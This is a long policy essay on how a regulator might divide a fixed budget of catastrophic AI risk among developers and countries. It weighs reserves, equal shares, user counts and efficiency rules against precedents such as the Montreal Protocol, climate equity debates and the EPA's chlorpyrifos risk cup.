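The ITU takes back unused orbital positions because an empty slot is a waste. "Use it or lose it" is a much worse rule for a risk budget, because everyone is a little safer when some of the budget goes unused.

As with a baseline that the regulator keeps updating, A would rather find a barely profitable use for 20 spare units than lose them, which would raise total risk by up to 20 units. Holders of other scarce rights behave this way. Some satellite operators have moved an ageing satellite from one position to another to keep several registrations alive. From 2013, the EU halved a factory's free allowances if its output fell below half of its historical level. The economists Branger, Ponssard, Sartor and Sato estimated that cement makers shifted and raised production to stay above that threshold, which added roughly 5% to the EU's 2012 output of clinker,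 the main ingredient of cement.

Without any forfeit, though, A could hold 20 unused units simply to keep D out. One solution is a loan. A lends its spare units to the reserve for a fixed term, D uses them, and A gets them back at the end whether or not it needs them. A doesn't lose units by being careful, so it has no reason to use them up, and a modest fee would give it a reason to lend. D would have to plan around eventually returning the units, which is a real drawback if it wants to build a data centre.

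### Shares that expire or shrink

If allowances last five years and a fifth of them expire each year, 20 units become available annually. But if the regulator favours existing holders at renewal, the same holders will keep them. American mobile-phone companies, for example, hold radio licences that formally expire, but a company that has provided decent service can expect the Federal Communications Commission to renew them. If existing holders get no preference, though, one that expects to lose its units has little reason to pay for safeguards that take years to work.

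A shrinking share avoids the contest over renewal, and incumbents can plan for it from the start. If every allowance falls by 5% a year, the pool for latecomers exceeds the fixed reserve in the fourth year and reaches D's 40 units in the tenth. Ten years is a very long wait in AI, so shrinkage works better alongside a reserve. If the regulator holds back 15 units on the first day and shrinks the other shares by 5% a year, D can have 15 units immediately and 40 in the seventh year.

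Europe's fixed 5% reserve and the ITU's permanent plan both relied on guesses about future demand. A shrinking share relies less on such guesses, because the regulator can stop shrinking it if nobody new arrives.

### Ten years' grace under the Montreal Protocol

Latecomers can also get extra time to comply instead of units. The Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay its duties by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. Americans then used more than a kilogram each. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010.

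China and India stayed out at first, despite the grace period. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after rich countries had agreed to create a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals, which has since received more than $4 billion. Every UN member state has now ratified the treaty, and developing countries largely met the 2010 deadline. The grace period seems to have helped mainly in combination with the fund. It also had drawbacks. Some developing countries' CFC use kept rising into the 1990s, and smugglers brought CFCs into the United States from countries where factories could still make them. Delayed duties can also encourage expansion before a baseline date, as the early HCFC schedule threatened to do.

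A few more years of refrigerant leaks from poor countries delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but a catastrophe during a latecomer's grace period would be irreversible. The exemption would also be far larger in proportion. If D may create 40 units outside its limits, the others must share the remaining 60, as the table shows, and A could open a subsidiary in South to use D's exemption. A low ceiling like the 0.3 kilograms would limit these problems. The regulator might exempt any latecomer below 5 units, if it subtracted all such exemptions from the budget. It could more safely delay duties that cost money without directly reducing risk, such as fees and some reporting, and require the same safeguards from everyone from the first day.

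### Is it wise to let more developers in?

Everything so far assumes that latecomers should reach the frontier. Each additional developer brings another risk estimate that may be wrong and another set of secrets to steal, even though in principle a fifth or sixth developer adds nothing to total risk if it stays inside the same 100 units.

D may also be less safe than A at the same level of capability. It has less experience, probably fewer safety researchers, and a strong wish to catch up. If its estimated 15 units were really 30, and the other estimates were right, the total would be 115. A regulator could ask D to cover the upper estimate of its risk instead of the best estimate, and relax this requirement as D built a track record. D would then start with a system whose best estimate was perhaps 7 or 8 units. But A's estimates are uncertain too, and applying this standard only to newcomers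 would create a barrier to entry.

In a paper that sets out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules, and that America and its allies should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make its fear of an authoritarian lead unreasonable. The argument is more about who catches up than whether anyone should, so it doesn't imply that a regulator should refuse a share of the budget to a developer in, say, Brazil. Applying it strictly would also leave China little reason to sign any agreement, and if China didn't sign, its developers would create risk outside the budget.

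South might accept second rank in return for access to chips and models. If having more developers is dangerous, that access, perhaps with a share of A's profits, could replace a right to build frontier AI. This is probably the better deal for most countries, since few could run a frontier company anyway. But it depends on A continuing to supply them. A could cut off access during a quarrel, whereas a country with its own developer would keep some capability and have more say over the rules. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges "bridge powers", countries outside the American and Chinese camps at the frontier, to build advanced AI together before they become more dependent. It cites the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents.

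South could accept access for now and also keep a dormant claim on the reserve, which it could activate if A broke its supply contract, subject to the usual safety conditions. This would make the contract more credible and would add a developer only if the contract failed.

### Plan A: hold the leaders back

All the designs above move units from incumbents to latecomers. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, latecomers catch up because the leaders have to wait. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, from about 2030 to 2040. Dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier in the meantime. *AI 2040* recommends the deal but doesn't predict that it will happen as written.

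A ceiling on capability would let latecomers catch up. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate and time, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Companies also have to publish nearly all their research, including algorithms but not finished models. A company at the ceiling has to stop, while one below it can use the leaders' methods to keep improving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that catching up follows naturally from the slower pace and the openness, so it needs no separate programme.

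The main reason for this is fear of concentrated power. Kokotajlo argues that if AI systems eventually run most of the economy and the armed forces, whoever controls the AI controls everything. He would rather have many companies in several countries at roughly the same level than one company or government far ahead. He adds that even this could leave a dozen chief executives and three presidents in charge, so the plan also lets the public see how companies train their systems.

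The ceiling makes room for newcomers but doesn't limit the total risk. If 24 developers reach the ceiling, each can create only about 4 units of risk before the example budget runs out, so the ceiling would have to be lower, or the safeguards better, than with four developers. In a later set of proposals, Lifland and colleagues, some of whom also wrote Plan A, give "less than 1% existential risk per month" as an example of a limit a government might set for companies. If that applied to each company separately, one company could create a risk of about 11% a year, and 24 companies with independent risks could create about 94%. Plan A doesn't claim to make AI safe by ordinary standards. Kokotajlo considers every alternative worse, but he cites a chance of about 15% that everything ends in catastrophe even if the world adopts the plan. The example budget, fully used for eleven years, comes to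 1.1%.

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, objected that using a ceiling to spread AI is like using rent control to increase the supply of housing. He also argued that a company forced to publish its discoveries will make fewer of them. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts the second point and calls it an advantage, because fewer new algorithms would mean fewer that a secret project could use, and the world can't be made to forget an algorithm. It replies to the first point that AI as capable as the best human experts would spread fast enough without any race beyond that level. That answer is reasonable if such systems are close, but if they are decades away, as critics of the plan often believe, the ceiling would hold back useful products for little gain in safety.

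Krier raised another difficulty that the reply doesn't resolve. He said algorithms have become less important relative to computing power, so publishing them may not bring other companies to the frontier. The ceiling helps by giving a follower years to acquire chips. But under the plan, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips and send them only to licensed customers, so whoever issues the licences decides which companies catch up. A latecomer would still need something like a reserve of chips, even if no share of the risk budget is set aside for it.

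It would also depend on the openness lasting. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to dislike publishing their methods and thinks governments would have to force them. The authors' estimates of the chance that anything like Plan A happens range from 5% to 20%. In the discussion below the reply to Krier, they say that weaker transparency would also be consistent with the plan. Weaker transparency may still meet the plan's safety aims, but followers will catch up more slowly if only auditors see the leaders' methods.

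Other countries get less from Plan A than other companies might. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He calls including them a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because they can't do much with AI on their own. Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of the response, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists ten leading criticisms, and none concerns what these countries would receive. Before South agreed to stay below a ceiling set by others, it would want to know how many chips it could buy, when, and who could refuse to sell them.

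## Should shares be equal, and equal among whom?

Equal shares would remove much of the need for a reserve, because D would get the same allowance as A from the first day. But a regulator could set equal shares per developer, state, person or user, and each choice would divide the 100 units very differently.

| Equal shares per | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50 units (A 25, B 25) | 25 units (C) | 25 units (D) |
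| State | 33.3 units | 33.3 units | 33.3 units |
| Person | 7.5 units | 35 units | 57.5 units |
| User | 90 units (A 50, B 40) | 10 units (C) | 0 units |

North's share ranges from 7.5 units to 90, depending on what we count. Anyone who argues for equal shares therefore has to explain why they count one thing rather than another. Equal shares per user even give the three states the same amounts as grandfathering.

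The simplest option is to give each developer an equal share. A would have to cut its risk by 79%, while C would get 5 units more than it now uses. The equal-awards rule, from the mathematics of competing claims, would pass those units on to the other developers. The result is odd to the people exposed to the risk, since North, with about an eighth of the population, gets twice as much as South because it happens to have two companies.

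### One total, or one limit for every firm?

With four developers, an equal split of 100 units and a limit of 25 units per developer both allow each developer 25 units. If a fifth developer arrives, the equal split lowers each developer's allowance to 20 units and keeps the total at 100, while the limit lets the total rise to 125. Incumbents and newcomers both have reason to prefer the limit, since no developer has to give up units to let another in, but everyone else bears the extra risk.

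The example limit that Lifland and colleagues gave in August 2026, under 1% existential risk per month, applies to each company. If n companies all operate at the limit and their risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is

1 − 0.99¹²ⁿ.

| Companies at the limit | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 70% |

The middle row is close to the present situation, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Assuming that companies fail independently is pessimistic. If all ten companies' failures always coincided, the yearly risk would be 11%, the same as for one company. If no two failed in the same month, it would be 72%. For companies that use similar training methods, the risk is probably somewhere in between.

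A company could stay well below the limit. Lifland and colleagues point out that the limit also has the advantage of giving companies a reason to agree on algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because the switch would lower each company's own risk. But to hold the total at 1% a month, a regulator would have to limit each of five companies to about 0.2%, or each of ten to about 0.1%. Even one company at the original limit would use up the example annual budget in about three days.

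Uniform limits on compute have the same structure. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum.

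These limits are the same for a leader and a latecomer, so the leader couldn't do a larger run than the others, as it could if each company were allowed a flat percentage of its chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. But a company with ten times the chips could still carry out ten times as many permitted runs, and the thresholds don't cap the number of runs worldwide.

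How much the number of training runs matters depends on how danger grows with scale. If no model trained below 10²⁴ FLOP could cause a catastrophe, even a thousand such runs would create no catastrophic risk to divide. If every run carried a small risk, the total would grow with the number of runs, as it does with the number of companies. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because, they say, nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. They would also restrict research that makes small runs more powerful.

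Equal limits don't give every state an equal say in setting them. A council would govern the MIRI agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the parties can change the agreement's terms quickly.

### Two companies where there was one

If four developers share a budget of 100 units equally, developer A can gain by splitting into two companies. There are then five developers with 20 units each, so A's owners hold 40 units instead of 25. If the rule instead set a fixed limit of 25 units per firm, A's owners would hold 50, and rivals would lose nothing and have little reason to complain. If all four developers split in two under the fixed budget, each group of owners is back at 25 units, but the regulator has eight companies to inspect.

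This problem arose in American farm policy after Congress limited subsidies per person in 1970. Some large farms reorganised themselves into several legal "persons" and collected several payments. A regulator could treat companies under common control as one developer, which works for wholly owned subsidiaries but less well for partial ownership, which is common in AI. Google, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic, one of its main competitors. If the regulator merged the allowances of companies linked by a stake of 25% or more, investors would keep their stakes just below that threshold.

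The rule also penalises real mergers. If B and C merged to share safety staff, three developers would remain, with 33.3 units each. The merged company would have 16.7 fewer units than B and C had in total before.

### Equal shares per person

Splitting a company doesn't create any people, so a regulator that allocates equal shares per person avoids this problem. The argument for doing so comes from climate policy. Mathie (2022) summarises it in *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims*: emitting greenhouse gases uses up the atmosphere's capacity to absorb them, and nobody has a stronger claim to that capacity than anyone else, so everyone should have an equal share of the right to emit.

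The Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain made an influential version of the argument in 1991. The World Resources Institute, an American research group, had ranked India, China and Brazil among the countries most responsible for global warming. To calculate net emissions, it had divided credit for the carbon that oceans and forests absorb among countries in proportion to their emissions, so the largest polluters got the largest credit, as they would under grandfathering. Agarwal and Narain divided the credit by population instead, and India's responsibility nearly disappeared.

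The same choice arises in the running example, where present risk exceeds the budget by 100 units. If the regulator divides the budget in proportion to present risk, North is responsible for 90 of the excess units and East for 10. If it divides the budget by population, East is using only 20 of its 35 units, so North is responsible for the whole excess.

Agarwal and Narain concluded that India could double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the climate. In the India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, Harold Brookfield granted that they had raised "very real and pertinent issues" but accused them of "ingenious data manipulation". Agarwal and Narain's method shows who is entitled to emit, not what is safe. East is entitled to 35 units under the per-person rule, but if it goes from 20 to 35 before North has cut anything, the world's risk rises from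 200 units to 215.

A transition would have to address this timing problem. In the 1990s, Aubrey Meyer, a campaigner at the Global Commons Institute in London, proposed contraction and convergence, in which shares gradually become equal per person while the limit on total emissions falls. Meyer (2000) called the idea "equity for survival" and thought it could work only as part of an overall agreement founded on equal rights. If the example budget fell from 200 units to 100 over ten years while shares converged, the states would hold the following amounts.

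| | Total | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 units | 180 units | 20 units | 0 units |
| After 5 years | 150 units | 73.1 units | 33.8 units | 43.1 units |
| After 10 years | 100 units | 7.5 units | 35 units | 57.5 units |

East and South can expand while the total falls, because North makes all the cuts. But if the states used their full allowances, the gradual contraction would add about 500 more units of risk over the decade than an immediate limit of 100 would permit, or five years' worth of the budget.

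An earlier convergence date is worth a great deal to the poorer states. Suppose the total is 100 units from the start and only the shares change. South receives about 288 units over the decade if shares converge after ten years, and about 431 if they converge after five. At the earlier price of $100 million a unit, the difference is more than $14 billion. Negotiators could therefore agree on equality in principle and still disagree about most of what mattered. They would also have to choose a year for counting the population. Meyer's institute included such a cut-off year to answer the worry that countries would encourage population growth to gain emission rights.

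In 2009 Adair Turner, who chaired the British government's climate advisers, told members of Parliament that he couldn't imagine a feasible and fair global climate deal that did not end with roughly equal emission rights per person by mid-century. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let each country set its own target. Many philosophers and campaigners have supported equal shares per person, but no global climate treaty has adopted them.

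Supporters of equal shares also disagree about how past emissions should affect them. Some would ignore past emissions, some would give past high emitters less than an equal share, and others, like Meyer, would give them more for a transitional period (Caney 2012, *Just Emissions*). The philosopher Peter Singer would ignore past emissions because he thinks this would make an international consensus easier to reach.

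Singer's compromise has smaller drawbacks for AI than for climate. Much of the carbon dioxide that factories emitted decades ago is still in the air and leaves less room for today's emissions. But if A ran a risk last year and no harm resulted, that risk uses up none of this year's budget. A may still owe something to the people it endangered without their consent, and it still has the lead it gained by doing so. It could settle such a debt with money or access to its models, without changing anyone's allowance.

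### Why this one good and no other?

Caney believes in equality between people across the world, but he rejects equal shares of emissions. He argues that egalitarians want people to have equal overall packages of goods, not equality in every item, so a person with fewer emission permits and more of something else may have no complaint. *Isolationism and the Equal per Capita View* (2020) examines this objection that nobody should divide permits in isolation from development, poverty and trade.

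The objection also applies to the argument from common ownership. If the atmosphere belongs to everyone, so do other things outside national borders. Caney's list of eight includes fish in the oceans, minerals on the seabed and geostationary orbits. Someone who thinks people should share the global commons equally should want equal shares of the combined value of these resources. One country could then have more of the atmosphere and another more of the fish.

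Caney also argues that people want emission permits as a means to something else, mostly energy. Someone who may emit only three-quarters of a tonne of carbon dioxide loses nothing compared with someone who may emit a full tonne, provided more efficient equipment gives them just as much energy. Solar power or a hydroelectric dam could also make up the difference.

Both points apply to AI. People in South want medical advice, translation and better software, and few would care which company's allowance made them possible. If A supplied them on fair terms, South could do well with far fewer than 57.5 units. Better safeguards, like efficient equipment, let a developer serve more people with the same allowance. A now creates 0.24 units of risk per million users and B only 0.15, so B could serve many more people than A with the same allowance.

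A country with its own developer gets a secure supply and a say over the rules, and these goods are harder to replace. Caney's argument therefore supports South accepting fewer units in exchange for other benefits, but only if those benefits include some protection against being cut off.

Another, more practical argument for treating permits separately is that negotiators who tried to settle trade, poverty and development at the same time would never finish. Caney replies that they could agree on a minimum standard of justice without agreeing on a complete theory. He also cites the ozone treaties. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought agreement was possible only because the parties linked the limits on CFCs to new technology, financial help and the threat of trade restrictions. This is good evidence that a wider package can help. For AI, such a package could include the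 access to chips and models discussed earlier, although each addition would give the parties something else to dispute.

### A right to endanger or a right to be safe?

The analogy with the atmosphere fails in an important way, because every unit of a risk budget adds to a danger that everyone faces. The atmosphere, oceans and forests can absorb some carbon without serious harm, so a share of that capacity is a share of something useful.

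An equal right to impose risk and an equal right not to be exposed to it lead to different demands. If developers use the whole budget, everyone faces the same 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, whether A holds all 100 units or each state holds a third. Only a lower total would reduce that risk. An absolute right not to be exposed would reduce the budget to zero. A weaker version would require that people agree to the risk, or at least get something worthwhile in return.

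An equal right to impose risk makes sense where people endanger one another. Most people accept the danger from other drivers partly because they can drive too, but almost nobody can build a frontier model. If South receives 57.5 units and gives 40 of them to company D, D gains a right to impose risk that the other 2.3 billion people in South will never use.

In the climate debate, the political theorist Tim Hayward denied that there is any human right to pollute. Caney disagreed, arguing that people may need to emit to cook, keep warm and grow food, so the interests in life and health that make climate change wrong can also justify some emissions. This reply is much weaker for frontier AI, so Hayward's position fits AI better than it fits emissions. Nobody needs to train a more dangerous model to cook, keep warm or grow food, and a patient who needs a medicine that AI helped discover has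 a claim to the medicine, not to a share of the risk.

Caney also considers goods that people should have in equal amounts however much they have of everything else. His clearest example is the vote, because giving some citizens fewer votes denies their equal standing, and more money doesn't compensate for that. He doesn't think emission permits belong in this category, and he would presumably say the same of permits to train a model. But a decision about how much danger everyone must live with is much more like the decisions people vote on.

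The case for equality is therefore stronger in setting the size of the budget than in dividing it. If people had equal votes on the total, South would have 57.5% of them and could set the budget at 50 units instead of 100, even if A and B then used most of it. North would resist this, and its refusal would leave 180 units of risk outside any limit. A workable compromise might require separate majorities of states and of people for any increase in the total. North could then neither raise the total alone nor block an increase that East and South supported.

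### States with a share and no developer

If D abandons its plans, South has 57.5 units and nobody to use them. If South leaves them unused, the other two states can create at most 42.5 units of risk, but if it sells them to A and B, the total can return to 100. Russia's surplus under the Kyoto Protocol raised the same issue, because countries that bought its unused allowances could emit more.

Ganti (2023) describes a similar tension in climate policy. Large developing regions with low past emissions have a strong moral claim to much of the remaining carbon budget, but that budget is shrinking quickly and everyone has a duty to stay within it. Denying South its units because it might sell them would be unfair while A and B profit from theirs, but every unit South sells exposes everyone to risk, including its own people.

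States in South would probably choose the income over the added safety. Suppose South consisted of 100 equal states, each with 23 million people and 0.575 units. A state that sold its units would earn $57.5 million a year. If it kept them, more than 99% of the people made safer would live elsewhere. Each state would therefore have a reason to sell, even if all of them would prefer that none did.

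The price of a unit would also have little to do with the danger. At a hypothetical $100 million a unit, the whole budget is worth $10 billion a year, or about $1.25 for each person in the world. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a payment of $1.25 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of death would value a life at about $1,250. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, which would imply a payment of more than $10,000 per person. A real price would depend on what developers expected to earn from a unit, and nothing would make that match the harm they might cause.

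A fund could pay South to leave its units unused. North would have a clear reason to contribute, since its own people would be safer. Another option is to cancel part of every sale. If A had to buy two of South's units for each one it could use, a complete sale would add 28.75 units of risk instead of 57.5, and the total would stay below 72. South would probably get a lower price per unit, so it would bear part of the cost of protecting the world unless the fund made up the difference.

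Sales could also undo the equality that justified the shares. If A bought South's units permanently, South would spend the money and later generations would face a market much like the one grandfathering creates. Annual leases would avoid this. Henry Shue, another philosopher in the climate debate, argued that some emission rights should be impossible to sell, because a government might sell what its citizens needed and keep the proceeds. For AI, a ban on sales would keep total risk down, but a state with no developer would earn nothing from its share. A better safeguard might be to require that the income go directly to the public or to a health service.

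### Shares by number of users

Allocating allowances by number of users favours developers whose products people want. It improves on grandfathering in that it rewards B for creating less risk per user than A. B's allowance rises from 30 units to 40, while A's falls from 60 to 50. D still gets nothing, because it has to attract users to earn an allowance but can't build a product to attract them without one.

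The number of users is a poor measure of benefit. A person who asks for a recipe once a month counts as much as a doctor who relies on the model all day. Many people have accounts with both A and B and are counted twice, while a hospital with one account may use it to treat thousands of patients. The number also reflects the value of a developer's existing products, while much of the risk may come from research on the next model. In the example, at least three-quarters of the world's people use none of the products but still bear the risk.

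Developers would soon start recruiting users just to increase their allowance. If A gave away 100 million free accounts, its share would rise from 50 units to 54.5, and the extra units would be worth about $450 million. A could pay people more than $4 each to open an account they didn't want. Counting only paying customers would prevent this, but it would give more weight to users in rich countries. Counting hours of use would reward products that were hard to stop using.

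Market dominance would reinforce itself even if every account were real. A larger allowance would let A build a better model, which would attract more users and bring a larger allowance at the next count. A small developer with a safer and more useful product might still lose because it had no office software or phone system through which to distribute it.

A regulator could weaken this effect by giving less weight to additional users. If it set shares in proportion to the square root of each developer's user numbers, A would get 42.7 units, B 38.2 and C 19.1. But A could then raise its combined share to about 51 units by dividing its users between two companies. Any formula that favours small developers in this way also rewards large ones for splitting up.

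Another possibility is to credit users to the states where they live. If 300 million of A's 500 million users lived in South, South would receive 30 units and could lease them to A in return for reliable service, or give some to D. A would then gain less from its popularity, and South would have a stronger position in negotiations. But the poorest people would count least, since they are the least likely to have an account.

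## Should risk be allowed where it buys the most benefit?

A regulator would like to know how much good each unit of risk does, and the number of users is only a stand-in for that. Under the efficiency rule, each unit goes to the use that gains most from it. Suppose one more unit would let A produce extra benefits worth 8, and losing one would reduce B's benefits by 5. Moving a unit from B to A then adds 3 to the total benefit. The regulator can keep making such moves until the last unit yields the same benefit everywhere.

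In symbols, write Bᵢ(rᵢ) for the benefit that developer i produces from rᵢ units. The regulator wants the largest possible sum of these benefits while the allowances add up to 100. At the best division, every developer that holds an allowance satisfies

Bᵢ′(rᵢ) = λ,

where Bᵢ′ is the extra benefit from a little more risk and λ is the same number for everyone. A developer whose very first unit would yield less than λ gets nothing.

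Suppose two developers share 100 units of risk, and r units produce a benefit of 60√r for the first and 80√r for the second. The last unit each receives adds about 30/√r and 40/√r respectively. These are equal when the first developer has 36 units and the second has 64, which gives the highest total benefit, 1,000. An equal split gives 990, so finding the exact optimum adds little here, but a split of 90 to 10 in favour of the first gives only 822.

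The rule assumes that each extra unit of risk brings less benefit than the one before. If benefits grew as r²/10 for both developers, an equal split would satisfy the equation and give a total benefit of 500, while giving all 100 units to either developer would produce 1,000. Frontier research may partly work this way, since a developer with a small allowance might not be able to train a frontier model at all. The most efficient allocation would then concentrate the budget among very few developers.

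### When the best ratio gives the wrong list

A simple way to apply the rule is to rank uses by benefit per unit of risk and approve them in that order until the budget runs out. Suppose four uses compete for the 100 units of risk. Each must be approved in full or not at all, and benefits are measured in arbitrary points.

| Use | Risk | Benefit | Benefit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | 10 units | 300 | 30 |
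| Coding agent | 40 units | 800 | 20 |
| Customer chat | 5 units | 90 | 18 |
| Autonomous research | 60 units | 900 | 15 |

Choosing by rank selects the first three uses, which give a benefit of 1,190 for 55 units. Only 45 units remain, which is too few for autonomous research because it needs 60. The best set is the coding agent and autonomous research, which together use all 100 units and give a benefit of 1,700, even though this set leaves out the use with the best ratio.

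The ranking fails because each use must get all of its units or none. If autonomous research could run at three-quarters of its planned size for three-quarters of the benefit, it would fit into the remaining 45 units and the total benefit would be 1,865 points. Selling units at a single price fails too. Autonomous research yields 15 points of benefit a unit, so it would go ahead only if the price were no higher than 15. At that price drug discovery and chat would also go ahead, and total demand would be 115 units, which exceeds the budget. The regulator would have to compare combinations of uses instead.

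It should also consider whether to use the whole budget. Going from the first list to the second adds 510 points of benefit and 45 units of risk, or about 11.3 points per unit. If the public would give up more benefit than that to avoid a unit of risk, the first list is better and the 45 units should stay unused. Calling the second list "best" gives no weight to risk below the ceiling.

### The pesticide risk cup

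American pesticide regulators have faced a similar selection problem since the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. A pesticide may leave residues on food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure to it through food, drinking water and use around the home. All uses of a pesticide therefore share one limit, known as the risk cup. The limit applies to a dose rather than a probability of catastrophe, but each use still leaves less room for the others.

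Exposure to chlorpyrifos, an insecticide sold since 1965, has exceeded the permitted limit twice. Bueschen (2001), in *An Agreement Between EPA and Pesticide Manufacturers to Mitigate the Risks*, describes the first time from inside the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where she was a lawyer. The agency's 1999 draft assessment used a threefold safety margin for children and found the exposure from food acceptable. New data then showed that newborn rats were more sensitive than adults, so the agency applied the full tenfold margin, which cut the permitted dose by 70%. Exposure from food now exceeded the limit, and exposure at home was an even greater concern, with children at the greatest risk from both.

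In June 2000 the manufacturers of chlorpyrifos agreed to give up nearly all home and garden uses, phase out termite treatment, and end use on tomatoes and on apple trees after they blossom. They kept its use on most of its more than 40 crops, in baits with child-resistant packaging, and against mosquitoes and fire ants for public health. Use on golf courses also continued, at a quarter of the earlier maximum dose per acre. Before the agreement, about half of all chlorpyrifos had gone to non-farm uses.

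The manufacturers had a large part in the choice. EPA's lawyers were drafting an order to cancel the riskiest uses, and after several weeks of talks Dow, the leading producer, offered a proposal that became the starting point. The other basic manufacturers joined for the final eight days. A critic quoted by Mother Earth News accused the agency of deciding with Dow which uses would continue. An official confirmed the meetings but said that negotiation prevented long litigation and removed dangerous products sooner. The public had sent in thousands of comments on the draft assessment, but the families exposed at home were not represented in the negotiations.

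EPA (2020) found that food alone took up less than 10% of the limit for chlorpyrifos even for the most exposed group, but that all registered uses together exceeded it, again because of drinking water. The agency proposed keeping the pesticide's use on 11 crops in selected states. Its estimates of what chlorpyrifos was worth to growers varied enormously.

| Crop | Estimated benefit per acre | Who identified it as important |
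|---|---|---|
| Alfalfa | about $1 | manufacturers and other stakeholders |
| Wheat | about $1 | manufacturers and other stakeholders |
| Soybean | up to $4 | manufacturers and other stakeholders |
| Sugar beet | almost $500 in some areas | manufacturers and other stakeholders |
| Peach | up to $430 in the Southeast | EPA |
| Strawberry | over $7,800 in Oregon | EPA |

These figures show benefit per acre, but the efficiency rule depends on benefit per unit of exposure. A benefit of a dollar an acre is a weak argument by itself for including wheat, which evidently owes its place partly to being on the manufacturers' list. Wheat might still deserve that place if spraying it added almost nothing to drinking water.

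The courts then disagreed about whether EPA had to choose among uses. EPA (2015) had already said that some group of uses might meet the safety standard, even though it couldn't find that all of them together did. In 2021, under a court deadline, it withdrew permission for residues on every food crop. Soybean, sugar beet and cherry growers objected, but the agency rejected their objections. According to EPA's *Chlorpyrifos*, a history of its decisions, another court overturned the ban in 2023. That court ruled that the agency should have considered keeping some uses, and it pointed to the 11 crops. The manufacturers then gave up the other food uses, which have been illegal since July 2025.

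The EPA could consider benefits when choosing which pesticide uses to allow, but not when setting the limit on total risk. EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocation* (2024) describes the food safety test as "a risk-only analysis". An AI regulator would do well to follow this approach, using benefits to divide the risk budget but not to set its size. Otherwise every developer with a valuable product would argue for a budget of 150 units instead of 100.

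The separation protects only people whose exposure counts towards the risk cup. Farm workers' exposure on the job doesn't count, and the law lets EPA weigh risk against benefit for them. In 2020 the agency examined 288 ways of handling chlorpyrifos at work. Under its stricter safety margin, 119 were of concern even when workers wore gloves, coveralls and a respirator.

Dow sold the same chemical for use on tomatoes and soybeans, so it could give up the first use and keep the second. But each AI developer would prefer that its rivals give up their products. A closer parallel to AI is the law's requirement that EPA also add up the effects of different pesticides that harm the body in the same way, since different companies may make them.

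### What is a use worth, and who says so?

After 55 years of chlorpyrifos use, the EPA could only estimate its yearly benefit to crop production at between $19 million and $130 million. Estimates for a new AI model would be far rougher, and most of the information would come from the company that wants the allowance.

In the selection example, the coding agent with autonomous research beats the first three uses only if autonomous research is worth more than 390 points. Its developer could therefore claim that the research is worth 900 points when it is worth 380, and win 60 units that the regulator should have refused. An auction would discourage exaggeration, because the developer would have to pay for what it claimed to value. But the developer's bid would reflect the profit it expected, which may be very different from the benefit to society.

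Revenue has the same weakness. It fully counts customers won from a rival that served them almost as well, and undercounts benefits to people who never pay the developer, such as patients who later take a cheap generic drug. Like a count of paying users, it also favours rich customers. EPA used a better method. It estimated what growers would lose if they had to use the next best alternative, which is why the loss per acre was so low for soybeans and so high for Oregon strawberries. By that standard, A's chat service might be worth 10 points instead of 90 if its customers could easily move to B.

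When several uses share a general-purpose model, it is hard to say how much risk belongs to each. Suppose the coding agent and autonomous research run on the same model, and the risk listed for each includes the same 20 units from the chance that someone steals the model. Together the two uses then create 80 units of risk, not 100. Drug discovery and chat now also fit within the budget, and all four uses yield 2,090 points from 95 units. There is no obviously right way to divide the shared 20 units between the coding agent and autonomous research, but the choice would change their ratios of benefit to risk and perhaps their rank.

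Permitting each use separately also requires a way to keep the uses apart. Pesticide law does this by making it illegal to use a product on anything its label doesn't list. In 2000 EPA affected more than 800 chlorpyrifos products by changing the labels on the concentrated chemical that went into them. An AI developer could put similar conditions in its contracts and block some requests, but the conditions would be very hard to enforce once it had published the model's weights. If the chat service can also write malware on request, the 5 units assigned to it underestimate its risk.

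European regulators have begun to work on a related problem, which is how to weigh the information a safety test provides against its burden on the developer. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies a principle of EU law under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Weighing a model's benefits against its dangers is a different matter, but the paper's necessity test, under which an evaluation is necessary only if no less burdensome one would be equally effective, would transfer well. A regulator could ask whether a less dangerous system would bring the same benefit. If a specialised model could do the drug discovery with 3 units of risk, the developer should not get 10.

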